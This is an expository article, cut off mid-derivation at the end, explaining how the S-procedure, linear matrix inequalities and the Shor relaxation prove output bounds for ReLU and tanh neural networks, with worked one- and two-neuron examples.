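# The S-procedure and what it loses in neural network certificates

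## Certificates, activations and quadratic constraints

A neural network certificate is a proof that the output of a trained network satisfies some inequality for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all. The S-procedure, a technique from control theory, builds such proofs by adding known quadratic inequalities with nonnegative weights to derive the desired inequality.

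The standard example is image classification. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most some small ε. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, define the worst-case margin of a wrong class as the largest lead over the right class that the attacker can give it. If that margin is negative for every wrong class, the attacker cannot change the answer. An upper bound below zero on each margin is enough to prove this. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, consider the more general question of whether a network maps every input in a given set into a given set of safe outputs. This also covers networks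 used as controllers, whose commands have to stay within limits.

### Networks, and why exact answers are expensive

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry of the result:

$$x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k).$$

Each entry of $x^{k+1}$ is the output of one neuron. The last layer usually has no activation. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation $\max(0,x)$. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

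Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read, with two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

$$a_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad a_2=\max(0,x_2),\quad a_3=\max(0,-x_2),\quad f=a_1+a_2-a_3.$$

Since $a_2-a_3=x_2$, the output is $\max(0,x_1-x_2)+x_2$, which is the larger of the two inputs. A certificate for this network might be a proof that $f\le 1$ whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. This bound is obvious once one notices that the network computes a maximum, but it is rarely so easy to recognize a function from trained weights. Bollig also gives a network of the same shape, with weights like 0.33 and 1.13, whose function is much harder to guess.

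Brute force works for a network with three neurons. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on the inputs that produce that pattern. We can then find its largest value on those inputs quickly by solving a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities. Three neurons have eight patterns and so require eight linear programs, but a hundred neurons have $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check.

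This growth is probably unavoidable in general. Deciding whether some input in the set violates the inequality is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. The NP-completeness claim goes back to *Reluplex* (2017). *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in its proof and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

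Their construction for that case starts from a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The two ReLUs in $\max(0,\tfrac12-x_i)+\max(0,x_i-\tfrac12)$ add up to $\tfrac12$ only if $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, and to less in between. For each clause, the network subtracts one more ReLU, which at such 0-or-1 inputs is zero if the clause holds and positive if it fails. The total output then reaches $n/2$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a certificate that the output stays below $n/2$ would prove that the formula has no solution. The difficulty comes entirely from the on-or-off choices of the ReLUs, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

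A certificate covers every input, so deciding exactly whether it holds is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this problem is coNP-hard for two-layer networks. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is coNP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the network may be deep.

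*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes two kinds of verification tools. Complete verifiers settle every question but need exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation that a computer can handle in polynomial time, but they leave some questions open. The S-procedure is an incomplete method. It is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, and conservative, meaning that it fails to prove some true statements. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the approach as enclosing the set of possible outputs in a larger set and checking that the larger set is safe. If it is, the network is safe too. If the larger set extends outside the safe region, the proof fails without showing whether the network is unsafe or the enclosure is too big.

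### Quadratic forms and matrix inequalities

A quadratic form is a sum of squares and products of variables with coefficients, and a symmetric matrix records the coefficients. In two variables,

$$\begin{pmatrix} v_1 & v_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ b & c\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2\end{pmatrix}= a v_1^2+2b\,v_1v_2+c\,v_2^2 .$$

The matrix is positive semidefinite if the form is nonnegative for all $v_1$ and $v_2$. For a 2-by-2 matrix, this is equivalent to $a\ge 0$, $c\ge 0$ and $ac\ge b^2$. The matrix with $a=c=1$ and $b=-1$ meets these conditions, and its form is $(v_1-v_2)^2$. The matrix with $a=c=1$ and $b=2$ has only positive entries but is not positive semidefinite, since its form $v_1^2+4v_1v_2+v_2^2$ equals −2 at $(1,-1)$.

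Most inequalities about networks also contain linear terms and constants, such as biases. Appending a 1 to the vector brings these in:

$$v^\top A v+2b^\top v+c=\begin{pmatrix} v\\ 1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix} A & b\\ b^\top & c\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This quadratic function is nonnegative for every $v$ exactly when the enlarged matrix is positive semidefinite. Positive semidefiniteness immediately implies that the function is nonnegative. Conversely, suppose the function is nonnegative everywhere, and take any vector whose last entry is $t\ne 0$. Dividing the vector by $t$ makes its last entry 1 and divides the form by $t^2$, which does not change its sign. The case $t=0$ follows by continuity.

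Now let a coefficient be unknown. For which $c$ is $x^2-2x+c$ nonnegative everywhere? The enlarged matrix has to satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}+c\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means positive semidefinite. By the 2-by-2 test, the answer is $c\ge 1$. A condition of this kind is a linear matrix inequality. The general form, in the lecture notes Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009), is $F_0+x_1F_1+\dots+x_nF_n\succeq 0$, with fixed symmetric matrices $F_i$ and unknown numbers $x_i$. A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function of the unknowns under such a condition. Minimizing $c$ in the example gives $c=1$, and this is already a miniature certificate: it proves that $2x-x^2\le 1$ for every $x$. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*,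 point out that semidefinite programs are convex and not much harder to solve than linear programs, although they are far more general. Proof methods that end in a linear matrix inequality are attractive for this reason.

### Boxes, balls and activations

Fazlyab and colleagues replace the network's activation functions with inequalities that the activations always satisfy. The vector $v$ contains the input and the outputs of all neurons. A quadratic constraint is an inequality $q(v)\ge 0$ that holds for every $v$ the network can produce, where $q$ is a polynomial of degree at most two, so linear inequalities also qualify. A constraint is useful only if it fails for some $v$ the network cannot produce, so its matrix must not be positive semidefinite.

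An interval $l\le x\le u$ becomes

$$(x-l)(u-x)\ge 0 .$$

Inside the interval both factors are nonnegative, and outside it exactly one of them is negative. A box, the product of several intervals, takes one such constraint per coordinate. The perturbed images of the classification example form a box, so a 28-by-28 greyscale picture brings 784 constraints before the first neuron. A ball of radius $r$ around a point $p$ needs only one, in any dimension:

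$$r^2-\|x-p\|^2=\begin{pmatrix} x\\ 1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix} -I & p\\ p^\top & r^2-p^\top p\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\ge 0 .$$

For a ReLU neuron with input $x$ and output $y$, Raghunathan and colleagues use three conditions:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y(x-y)=0 .$$

The constraints $y\ge 0$, $y\ge x$ and $y(y-x)=0$ hold exactly when $y=\max(0,x)$. The equation forces $y=0$ or $y=x$. If $y=0$, then $y\ge x$ gives $x\le 0$, so $\max(0,x)=0$. If $y=x$, then $y\ge 0$ gives $x\ge 0$, so $\max(0,x)=x$. Conversely, $\max(0,x)$ is at least 0, at least $x$, and equal to one of the two. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the last condition as $y(x-y)\ge 0$. This describes the same points because the two linear inequalities already imply $y(x-y)\le 0$.

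In a network, $x$ is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting that function for $x$ keeps every condition at degree two, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the resulting system for a network of any depth, including biases. These constraints describe the ReLU network exactly, so maximizing the output under them gives the true worst case and is exactly as hard as the original problem. Any loss comes later, from the method used to draw conclusions from the constraints.

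Smooth activations are less obliging. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through the origin. For positive $x$ it lies between 0 and $x$, for negative $x$ between $x$ and 0, and so $y=\tanh(x)$ always satisfies

$$y(x-y)\ge 0 .$$

This sector bound confines the curve to the wedge between the lines $y=0$ and $y=x$. At $x=5$ the wedge allows every $y$ from 0 to 5, while $\tanh(5)$ is about 0.9999. Adding $1-y^2\ge 0$ narrows the range to between 0 and 1, which is still an interval rather than a single value. The ReLU avoids this looseness because its graph runs along the edges of the same wedge, so two linear inequalities can exclude the rest of the wedge.

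Fazlyab and colleagues suggest intersecting several sectors, or narrowing the sector once bounds on $x$ are available. For example, if $x$ lies between 1 and 2, the lines through the origin with slopes $\tanh(2)/2\approx 0.48$ and $\tanh(1)\approx 0.76$ enclose the curve $y=\tanh(x)$. At $x=1.5$, these lines restrict $y$ to between 0.72 and 1.14, and its true value is 0.91.

Khalife and colleagues measured how much output bounds tighten when the quadratic constraints describe the activation more closely. They fitted candidate quadratics to sample points of the tanh curve and proved with algebraic certificates that the candidates hold for all inputs from −20 to 20, giving nine constraints per neuron. Then they bounded the outputs of randomly generated tanh networks in 27 sizes, with 100 networks for each size. Depending on the size, the generic pair $y(x-y)\ge 0$ and $1-y^2\ge 0$ gave output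 intervals that were on average 38.7% to 94.8% wider than those from the nine tailored constraints. On the largest networks, with six layers of 64 neurons, the average computation took 378 seconds with the tailored constraints and 17.6 seconds with the generic pair. The percentages may not carry over to trained networks, since these weights were random, but the tailored constraints would very likely still give narrower intervals.

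### How many constraints a network brings

A ReLU network with 100 neurons and 10 inputs in a box has 310 constraints. The box gives 10, and the neurons give 200 linear inequalities and 100 quadratic equations. The neurons' 300 constraints are neuron-wise, meaning each involves the input and output of only one neuron. Certification methods commonly add an interval for each neuron's output, which brings the total to 410. Fazlyab and colleagues also include constraints that couple two neurons, one for each of the 4,950 pairs. A tanh network of the same size has 200 neuron-wise constraints with the generic description and 900 with the tailored one.

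Fast preprocessing can reduce these numbers. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's input is never positive on the input set, its output is always 0 and the neuron can be removed. If the input is never negative, the output equals the input. Only neurons whose sign remains undecided need the three ReLU conditions. In Bollig's maximum network, if both inputs range from 1 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, then $a_2=x_2$ and $a_3=0$, and only $a_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ remains undecided. That leaves five constraints, two for the box and three for the neuron. Getting down to one would require the inputs to form a ball and every neuron to be decided. The network would then be an affine function on that ball, and its maximum could be computed by hand.

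## How the S-procedure turns many constraints into one matrix inequality

Suppose the quadratic constraints $q_1(v)\ge 0,\dots,q_m(v)\ge 0$ hold for every vector $v$ that a network can produce on its input set, and we want to prove a claim $q_0(v)\ge 0$. If the claim is that the output is at most $d$, then $q_0$ is $d$ minus the output. The S-procedure looks for nonnegative numbers $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, the multipliers, such that

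$$q_0(v)-\sum_{i=1}^m \tau_i\,q_i(v)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } v .$$

The proof that this is sound takes two lines. If $v$ satisfies all the constraints, then every $\tau_i q_i(v)$ is a product of nonnegative numbers, so

$$q_0(v)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^m \tau_i\,q_i(v)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If a constraint is an equation, $q_i(v)=0$, its term vanishes whatever the sign of $\tau_i$, so its multiplier may be negative.

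The condition has to hold for every $v$, including vectors that no input produces. This is stronger than the claim requires, but much easier to check. The left side is a single quadratic function, so we only need its enlarged matrix to be positive semidefinite. That matrix depends linearly on the multipliers, so we can find them by solving a linear matrix inequality.

Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006), in *On the S-procedure and some variants*, call the S-procedure lossless when suitable multipliers exist for every true claim. They note that this happens only in special cases.

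### Farkas' lemma and the linear case

For linear inequalities, the same recipe misses nothing. Ahmadi and Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 12*, set the S-procedure beside the homogeneous version of Farkas' lemma: the inequality $a_0^\top v\ge 0$ follows from $a_1^\top v\ge 0,\dots,a_m^\top v\ge 0$ exactly when

$$a_0=\lambda_1a_1+\dots+\lambda_ma_m\qquad\text{with all }\lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

This is the S-procedure for linear functions. A linear function with no constant term can be nonnegative everywhere only if it is zero, so the difference between the claim and the weighted sum must be zero.

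Under the constraints $v_1\ge 0$ and $v_1+2v_2\ge 0$, the claim $3v_1+4v_2\ge 0$ is true because it is the first constraint plus twice the second. No nonnegative weights produce the claim $v_2\ge 0$, and it is false at $v=(2,-1)$, which satisfies both constraints. The lemma guarantees that either nonnegative weights produce the claim or some $v$ satisfies every constraint and violates the claim. The nonnegative combinations of the $a_i$ form a cone. If $a_0$ lies outside this cone, some plane through the origin has the cone on one side and $a_0$ strictly on the other. The vector perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward the cone's side, satisfies every constraint and violates the claim.

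Quadratic constraints have no such guarantee. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, give the constraints

$$u^2\ge 1,\qquad v^2\ge 1,\qquad u\ge 0,\qquad v\ge 0,$$

which obviously imply $uv\ge 1$. The S-procedure would need

$$uv-1-\tau_1(u^2-1)-\tau_2(v^2-1)-\tau_3u-\tau_4v\ \ge\ 0$$

for all real $u$ and $v$. Now put $u=t$ and $v=-t$. The quadratic part becomes $-(1+\tau_1+\tau_2)t^2$, which is negative and outweighs everything else once $t$ is large. No choice of multipliers works, although the claim is true.

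A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov used the technique in 1944 to study the stability of nonlinear control systems, according to Derinkuyu and Pınar "without any theoretical justification". What was missing was presumably an account of when suitable multipliers exist, since soundness follows from the two-line argument above. V. A. Yakubovich's theorem of 1971 settled this question for one constraint. Pólik and Terlaky trace the name to a book by Aizerman and Gantmacher, who called the technique the "S-method". The S was an auxiliary matrix, named for stability, that they used to build a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease proves that a system settles down.

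### One neuron by hand

Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. The largest output is clearly 1. To prove $y\le 1$ with the S-procedure, we use the input constraint $1-x^2\ge 0$ and the ReLU equation $y(x-y)=0$. The proof is the identity

$$1-y=\tfrac12(1-x^2)+y(x-y)+\tfrac12\left[(x-y)^2+(1-y)^2\right].$$

Expanding the right side cancels the terms in $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ and leaves $1-y$. The multipliers are the coefficients of the constraints, ½ for the input constraint and 1 for the ReLU equation. The linear constraints $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$ have multiplier zero. The bracket is a sum of squares, so it is nonnegative for all real $x$ and $y$.

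With the variables in the order $(x,y,1)$, the remainder is

$$\tfrac12\left[(x-y)^2+(1-y)^2\right]=\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 0, ½ and 3/2, so it is positive semidefinite. The eigenvalue 0 has eigenvector $(1,1,1)$, which represents $x=1$, $y=1$, the point where the network reaches the bound. At that point $1-y$ and both constraint terms are zero, so the remainder must be zero too. For the same reason, the matrix in any proof of an exact bound has a zero eigenvalue.

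Where do ½ and 1 come from? Call the unknown multipliers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and let the bound $d$ be unknown too. The S-procedure requires

$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma&-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}&0\\[2pt]-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}&\lambda&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&-\tfrac12&d-\gamma\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

For $0<\lambda<4\gamma$ the upper left 2-by-2 block is positive definite, meaning that its form is positive except at zero. The whole matrix is then positive semidefinite exactly when its determinant is nonnegative, which works out to

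$$d\ \ge\ \gamma+\frac{\gamma}{\lambda(4\gamma-\lambda)} .$$

For a given $\gamma$, the best choice is $\lambda=2\gamma$, which makes the right side $\gamma+1/(4\gamma)$. Its minimum is 1, at $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$. Other multipliers still give valid but weaker bounds, such as $y\le 1.25$ from $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=2$. For a real network, a semidefinite programming solver does this minimization over hundreds or thousands of multipliers at once.

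### Assembling the inequality for one layer

Fazlyab and colleagues organize the same calculation for networks of any size. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=W^1\phi(W^0x+b^0)+b^1 .$$

Let $x^0$ be the input and $x^1$ the outputs of the hidden neurons. Every quadratic function in the proof is a function of the vector $(x^0,x^1,1)$. Three symmetric matrices $P$, $Q$ and $S$ describe the input set, the activations and the claim, respectively. Each is easiest to write in its own variables, so the method rewrites all three in terms of the common vector before adding them.

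The matrix $P$ encodes a quadratic constraint on the input alone, in the variables $(x^0,1)$. For a box $l\le x^0\le u$, it is a weighted sum of the interval constraints. In the scaling that Fazlyab and colleagues use,

$$\begin{pmatrix}x^0\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}P\begin{pmatrix}x^0\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\sum_j\gamma_j(x^0_j-l_j)(u_j-x^0_j),\qquad \gamma_j\ge 0 .$$

There is one multiplier $\gamma_j$ per coordinate. To move $P$ into the common vector, we need a matrix that picks $x^0$ and the 1 out of $(x^0,x^1,1)$:

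$$M_{\rm in}(P)=\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}P\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This only pads $P$ with zeros in the rows and columns of the neurons.

The matrix $Q$ encodes what is known about the activation function, in the variables $(z,y,1)$, where $z$ holds the inputs of the neurons and $y$ their outputs. For ReLU neurons its quadratic form is twice

$$\sum_i\Big[\lambda_i\,y_i(z_i-y_i)+\nu_i(y_i-z_i)+\eta_i\,y_i\Big]+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\big((z_i-z_j)-(y_i-y_j)\big).$$

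The first sum contains the three ReLU conditions. The second relies on the fact that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and rises by at most the same amount, so for any two neurons both factors have the same sign or one is zero. The multipliers $\nu_i$, $\eta_i$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ must be nonnegative, while $\lambda_i$ may have either sign because it multiplies an equation. If preprocessing shows that a neuron is always active, $y_i\ge z_i$ becomes an equation too, and $\nu_i$ may be negative. This gives the solver more choices, which can improve the bound and never worsens it.

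The weights of the first layer enter when we substitute $z=W^0x^0+b^0$ and $y=x^1$:

$$M_{\rm mid}(Q)=\begin{pmatrix}W^0&0&b^0\\0&I&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}Q\begin{pmatrix}W^0&0&b^0\\0&I&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the right-hand factor by $(x^0,x^1,1)$ gives $(W^0x^0+b^0,\;x^1,\;1)$, which is exactly the vector that $Q$ expects.

The matrix $S$ encodes the claim, in the variables $(x,f(x),1)$. For the claim $c^\top f(x)\le d$ it is

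$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&-c\\0&-c^\top&2d\end{pmatrix},$$

with quadratic form $2(d-c^\top f(x))$. The second layer's weights enter through $f(x)=W^1x^1+b^1$:

$$M_{\rm out}(S)=\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\\0&W^1&b^1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}S\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\\0&W^1&b^1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the sign convention used here, the one-layer theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues states that the claim holds for every input in the set if some admissible $P$ and $Q$ satisfy

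$$M_{\rm out}(S)-M_{\rm in}(P)-M_{\rm mid}(Q)\ \succeq\ 0 .$$

They state it with the sign of $S$ reversed and the sum of the three terms negative semidefinite, which is the same condition. The proof is the soundness argument again. For an input $x^0$ in the set, let $x^1$ be the neurons' outputs, and evaluate the three quadratic forms at $(x^0,x^1,1)$. The form of $M_{\rm in}(P)$ is nonnegative because $x^0$ lies in the input set, and the form of $M_{\rm mid}(Q)$ is nonnegative because $x^1$ comes from the activation function. By the matrix inequality, the form of $M_{\rm out}(S)$ is at least their sum, so it is nonnegative too.

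A network with two neurons shows the assembly at work. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$, with $x$ again between −1 and 1. Here $W^0$ is the column $(1,-1)$, $W^1$ is the row $(1,1)$ and the biases are zero. With multiplier $\gamma$ for the input, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the two ReLU equations and zero for everything else, the three terms in the variables $(x,y_1,y_2,1)$ add up to

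$$M_{\rm out}-M_{\rm in}-M_{\rm mid}=\begin{pmatrix}2\gamma&-\lambda_1&\lambda_2&0\\-\lambda_1&2\lambda_1&0&-1\\\lambda_2&0&2\lambda_2&-1\\0&-1&-1&2d-2\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

The opposite signs of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the first row come from the opposite weights in $W^0$. For $\gamma=\tfrac12$, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ and $d=1$, the quadratic form is $(x-y_1+y_2)^2+(1-y_1-y_2)^2$. This sum of squares is nonnegative, which proves $|x|\le 1$ on the interval.

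### Why the solver chooses P and Q

One could fix $P$ and $Q$ in advance, by giving every constraint the same weight. The S-procedure would still be sound, but usually much weaker. Consider the square $-1\le x_1,x_2\le 1$. With fixed multipliers, its two interval constraints merge into one quadratic constraint,

$$\gamma_1(1-x_1^2)+\gamma_2(1-x_2^2)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Adding several constraints with fixed nonnegative weights gives a single constraint, called an aggregate. When both weights are positive, the aggregate describes an ellipse through the four corners of the square. Equal weights give the circle of radius $\sqrt2$. On the square, $2x_1+x_2$ is at most 3, but on the circle it reaches $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. With $\gamma_1=2\gamma_2$, the ellipse is narrower in the $x_1$ direction, and the maximum of $2x_1+x_2$ on it is exactly 3. For $x_1+2x_2$, the best ellipse has $\gamma_2=2\gamma_1$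 instead.

So the best aggregate depends on the property being certified. Fazlyab and colleagues give this as their reason for making $P$ a decision variable, which lets the solver fit the enclosure of the input set to that property. The same applies to $Q$ and the activations. If the safe set has several faces, each face gets its own matrix inequality with its own $P$ and $Q$. Certifying an image classifier with ten classes takes nine such inequalities, one per wrong class.

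This freedom adds little difficulty because the condition stays linear in the unknowns. The entries of $P$ and $Q$ are linear in the multipliers, and the matrices that multiply them on either side contain only the trained weights and biases, which are fixed. The bound $d$ also enters linearly, so we can minimize it in the same semidefinite program instead of testing one value after another.

Linearity fails for some other questions. If the weights $W^0$ were unknown too, as they are during training, the middle term would contain products of weights and multipliers. Linearity also fails when Fazlyab and colleagues look for the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all outputs, because $S$ then contains the square of the ellipsoid's matrix. In that case, the Schur complement, a standard reformulation with a larger matrix, makes the problem convex again.

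The matrix $S$ has rows for the input and the output because some claims involve both. In one experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to control a system with two state variables. The next state depends on the current state, which is the network's input, and on the command, which is its output. The researchers added two ReLU layers to clip the command to its limits, then bounded the next state in several directions. From these bounds, they found that if both state variables start between −0.65 and 0.65, they stay there at every later step.

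### Several layers

For deeper networks the method stacks the layers. Let $\mathbf x=(x^0,x^1,\dots,x^\ell)$ contain the input and the outputs of all $\ell$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers, define

$$\mathbf A=\begin{pmatrix}W^0&0&0\\0&W^1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf b=\begin{pmatrix}b^0\\b^1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf B=\begin{pmatrix}0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\mathbf A\mathbf x+\mathbf b$ lists the inputs of all neurons, and $\mathbf B\mathbf x$ lists their outputs. The equation

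$$\mathbf B\mathbf x=\phi(\mathbf A\mathbf x+\mathbf b)$$

describes all hidden layers at once, as if they were a single layer. The vector $\mathbf x$ appears on both sides, since the outputs of the first layer are also the source of the second layer's inputs. Soundness does not suffer, because the argument only evaluates quadratic forms at signals that really occur in the network.

Let $\mathbf E^k$ be the matrix that picks layer $k$ out of $\mathbf x$. The three terms become

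$$M_{\rm in}(P)=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf E^0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!P\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf E^0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\rm mid}(Q)=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf A&\mathbf b\\\mathbf B&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!Q\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf A&\mathbf b\\\mathbf B&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

$$M_{\rm out}(S)=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf E^0&0\\W^\ell\mathbf E^\ell&b^\ell\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!S\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf E^0&0\\W^\ell\mathbf E^\ell&b^\ell\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

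and the condition $M_{\rm out}(S)-M_{\rm in}(P)-M_{\rm mid}(Q)\succeq 0$ is the same as before. Since $Q$ now covers the neurons of all layers, the pair multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$ can also connect neurons in different layers.

The matrix has one row for each input, one for each neuron and one for the constant. A network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons therefore gives a 111-by-111 matrix, however its neurons are arranged. Each constraint has one unknown multiplier. On a personal computer, Fazlyab and colleagues took an average of 0.8 seconds to compute each bound for randomly generated networks with 10 inputs and one hidden layer, and 165 seconds for those with five hidden layers.

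### The Shor relaxation

In the linear case, there is a counterexample whenever no suitable weights exist. The S-procedure has a similar property, but its counterexample is a matrix that may not correspond to any input. This matrix is the unknown in a second semidefinite program, the Shor relaxation.

To derive it, start from the original problem of maximizing the output $g(v)$ subject to $q_i(v)\ge 0$. Let $\hat v=(v,1)$, and let $G$ and $Q_i$ now be the symmetric matrices of $g$ and $q_i$ in the variables $\hat v$. For two symmetric matrices, let $\langle Q,X\rangle$ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Then

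$$q_i(v)=\hat v^\top Q_i\hat v=\langle Q_i,\hat v\hat v^\top\rangle .$$

The matrix $\hat v\hat v^\top$ contains every product of two variables, the variables themselves in its last column, and a 1 in the corner. Calling it $X$ makes the objective and all constraints linear in $X$:

$$\text{maximize }\langle G,X\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle Q_i,X\rangle\ge 0,\quad X_{\rm corner}=1,\quad X\succeq 0,\quad\operatorname{rank}X=1 .$$

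This is still the original problem in new notation, because a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in the corner always has the form $\hat v\hat v^\top$ for some real vector $v$. The rank condition is now the only source of difficulty. The Shor relaxation drops that condition and keeps the rest. It maximizes over a larger set, so its value is at least the original maximum. Raghunathan and colleagues use a Shor relaxation for ReLU networks, with a particular choice of constraints.

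To see how the relaxation relates to the S-procedure, let $J$ be the matrix with a 1 in the corner and zeros elsewhere. The S-procedure minimizes $d$ subject to

$$dJ-G-\sum_i\tau_iQ_i\ \succeq\ 0,\qquad \tau_i\ge 0 .$$

For two positive semidefinite matrices the number $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is never negative. Applying this to the matrix above and to any $X$ that the Shor relaxation allows gives

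$$0\ \le\ \Big\langle dJ-G-\sum_i\tau_iQ_i,\;X\Big\rangle=d-\langle G,X\rangle-\sum_i\tau_i\langle Q_i,X\rangle\ \le\ d-\langle G,X\rangle .$$

Every bound $d$ that the S-procedure proves is therefore at least as large as every value $\langle G,X\rangle$ in the relaxation. Two optimization problems that bound each other this way are duals. Ahmadi and Hall present the S-procedure and the relaxation as two approaches to the same bound, one starting from the multipliers and the other from the rank condition.

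For the single neuron on $[-1,1]$, the relaxation has the unknown matrix

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}X_{xx}&X_{xy}&X_x\\X_{xy}&X_{yy}&X_y\\X_x&X_y&1\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0$$

and maximizes $X_y$ subject to $X_{xx}\le 1$, $X_{xy}=X_{yy}$, $X_y\ge 0$ and $X_y\ge X_x$. The matrix with all entries 1 is allowed and has $X_y=1$. The multipliers ½ and 1 show that no allowed matrix does better, so the relaxation has the value 1 too.

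### Entries as inner products of vectors

For any positive semidefinite matrix, we can assign a vector to each row so that every entry is the inner product of the vectors for its row and column. Raghunathan and colleagues use this to picture the relaxation for one ReLU neuron. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector $\vec e$, and the numbers $x$ and $y$ become vectors $\vec x$ and $\vec y$. The entry $X_x$ is the projection $\vec x\cdot\vec e$, and $X_{xx}$ is the squared length $\|\vec x\|^2$. The rank is one exactly when all the vectors lie on the line through $\vec e$, where they behave like ordinary numbers. Without the rank condition, they may point in any direction.

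The constraints turn into geometry. An input interval from $l$ to $u$ confines $\vec x$ to a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec y\cdot(\vec x-\vec y)=0$, so $\vec y$ is perpendicular to $\vec x-\vec y$. By the theorem on angles in a semicircle, $\vec y$ then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. This sphere has centre $\tfrac12\vec x$ and radius $\tfrac12\|\vec x\|$, so the largest projection of $\vec y$ on $\vec e$ is

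$$\tfrac12\big(\vec x\cdot\vec e+\|\vec x\|\big).$$

For ordinary numbers this formula is $\tfrac12(x+|x|)$, which equals $\max(0,x)$. The relaxation replaces $|x|$ with the length $\|\vec x\|$, which is larger whenever $\vec x$ is not parallel to $\vec e$. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the relaxation loosens as the angle between $\vec x$ and $\vec e$ grows, so constraints that keep $\|\vec x\|$ small tighten it.

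On the interval $[-1,1]$, for instance, $\vec x$ may be a unit vector perpendicular to $\vec e$. Its projection is 0, as if the input were 0, yet the projection of $\vec y$ can be ½, while a real ReLU would output 0. The corresponding matrix has rank two:

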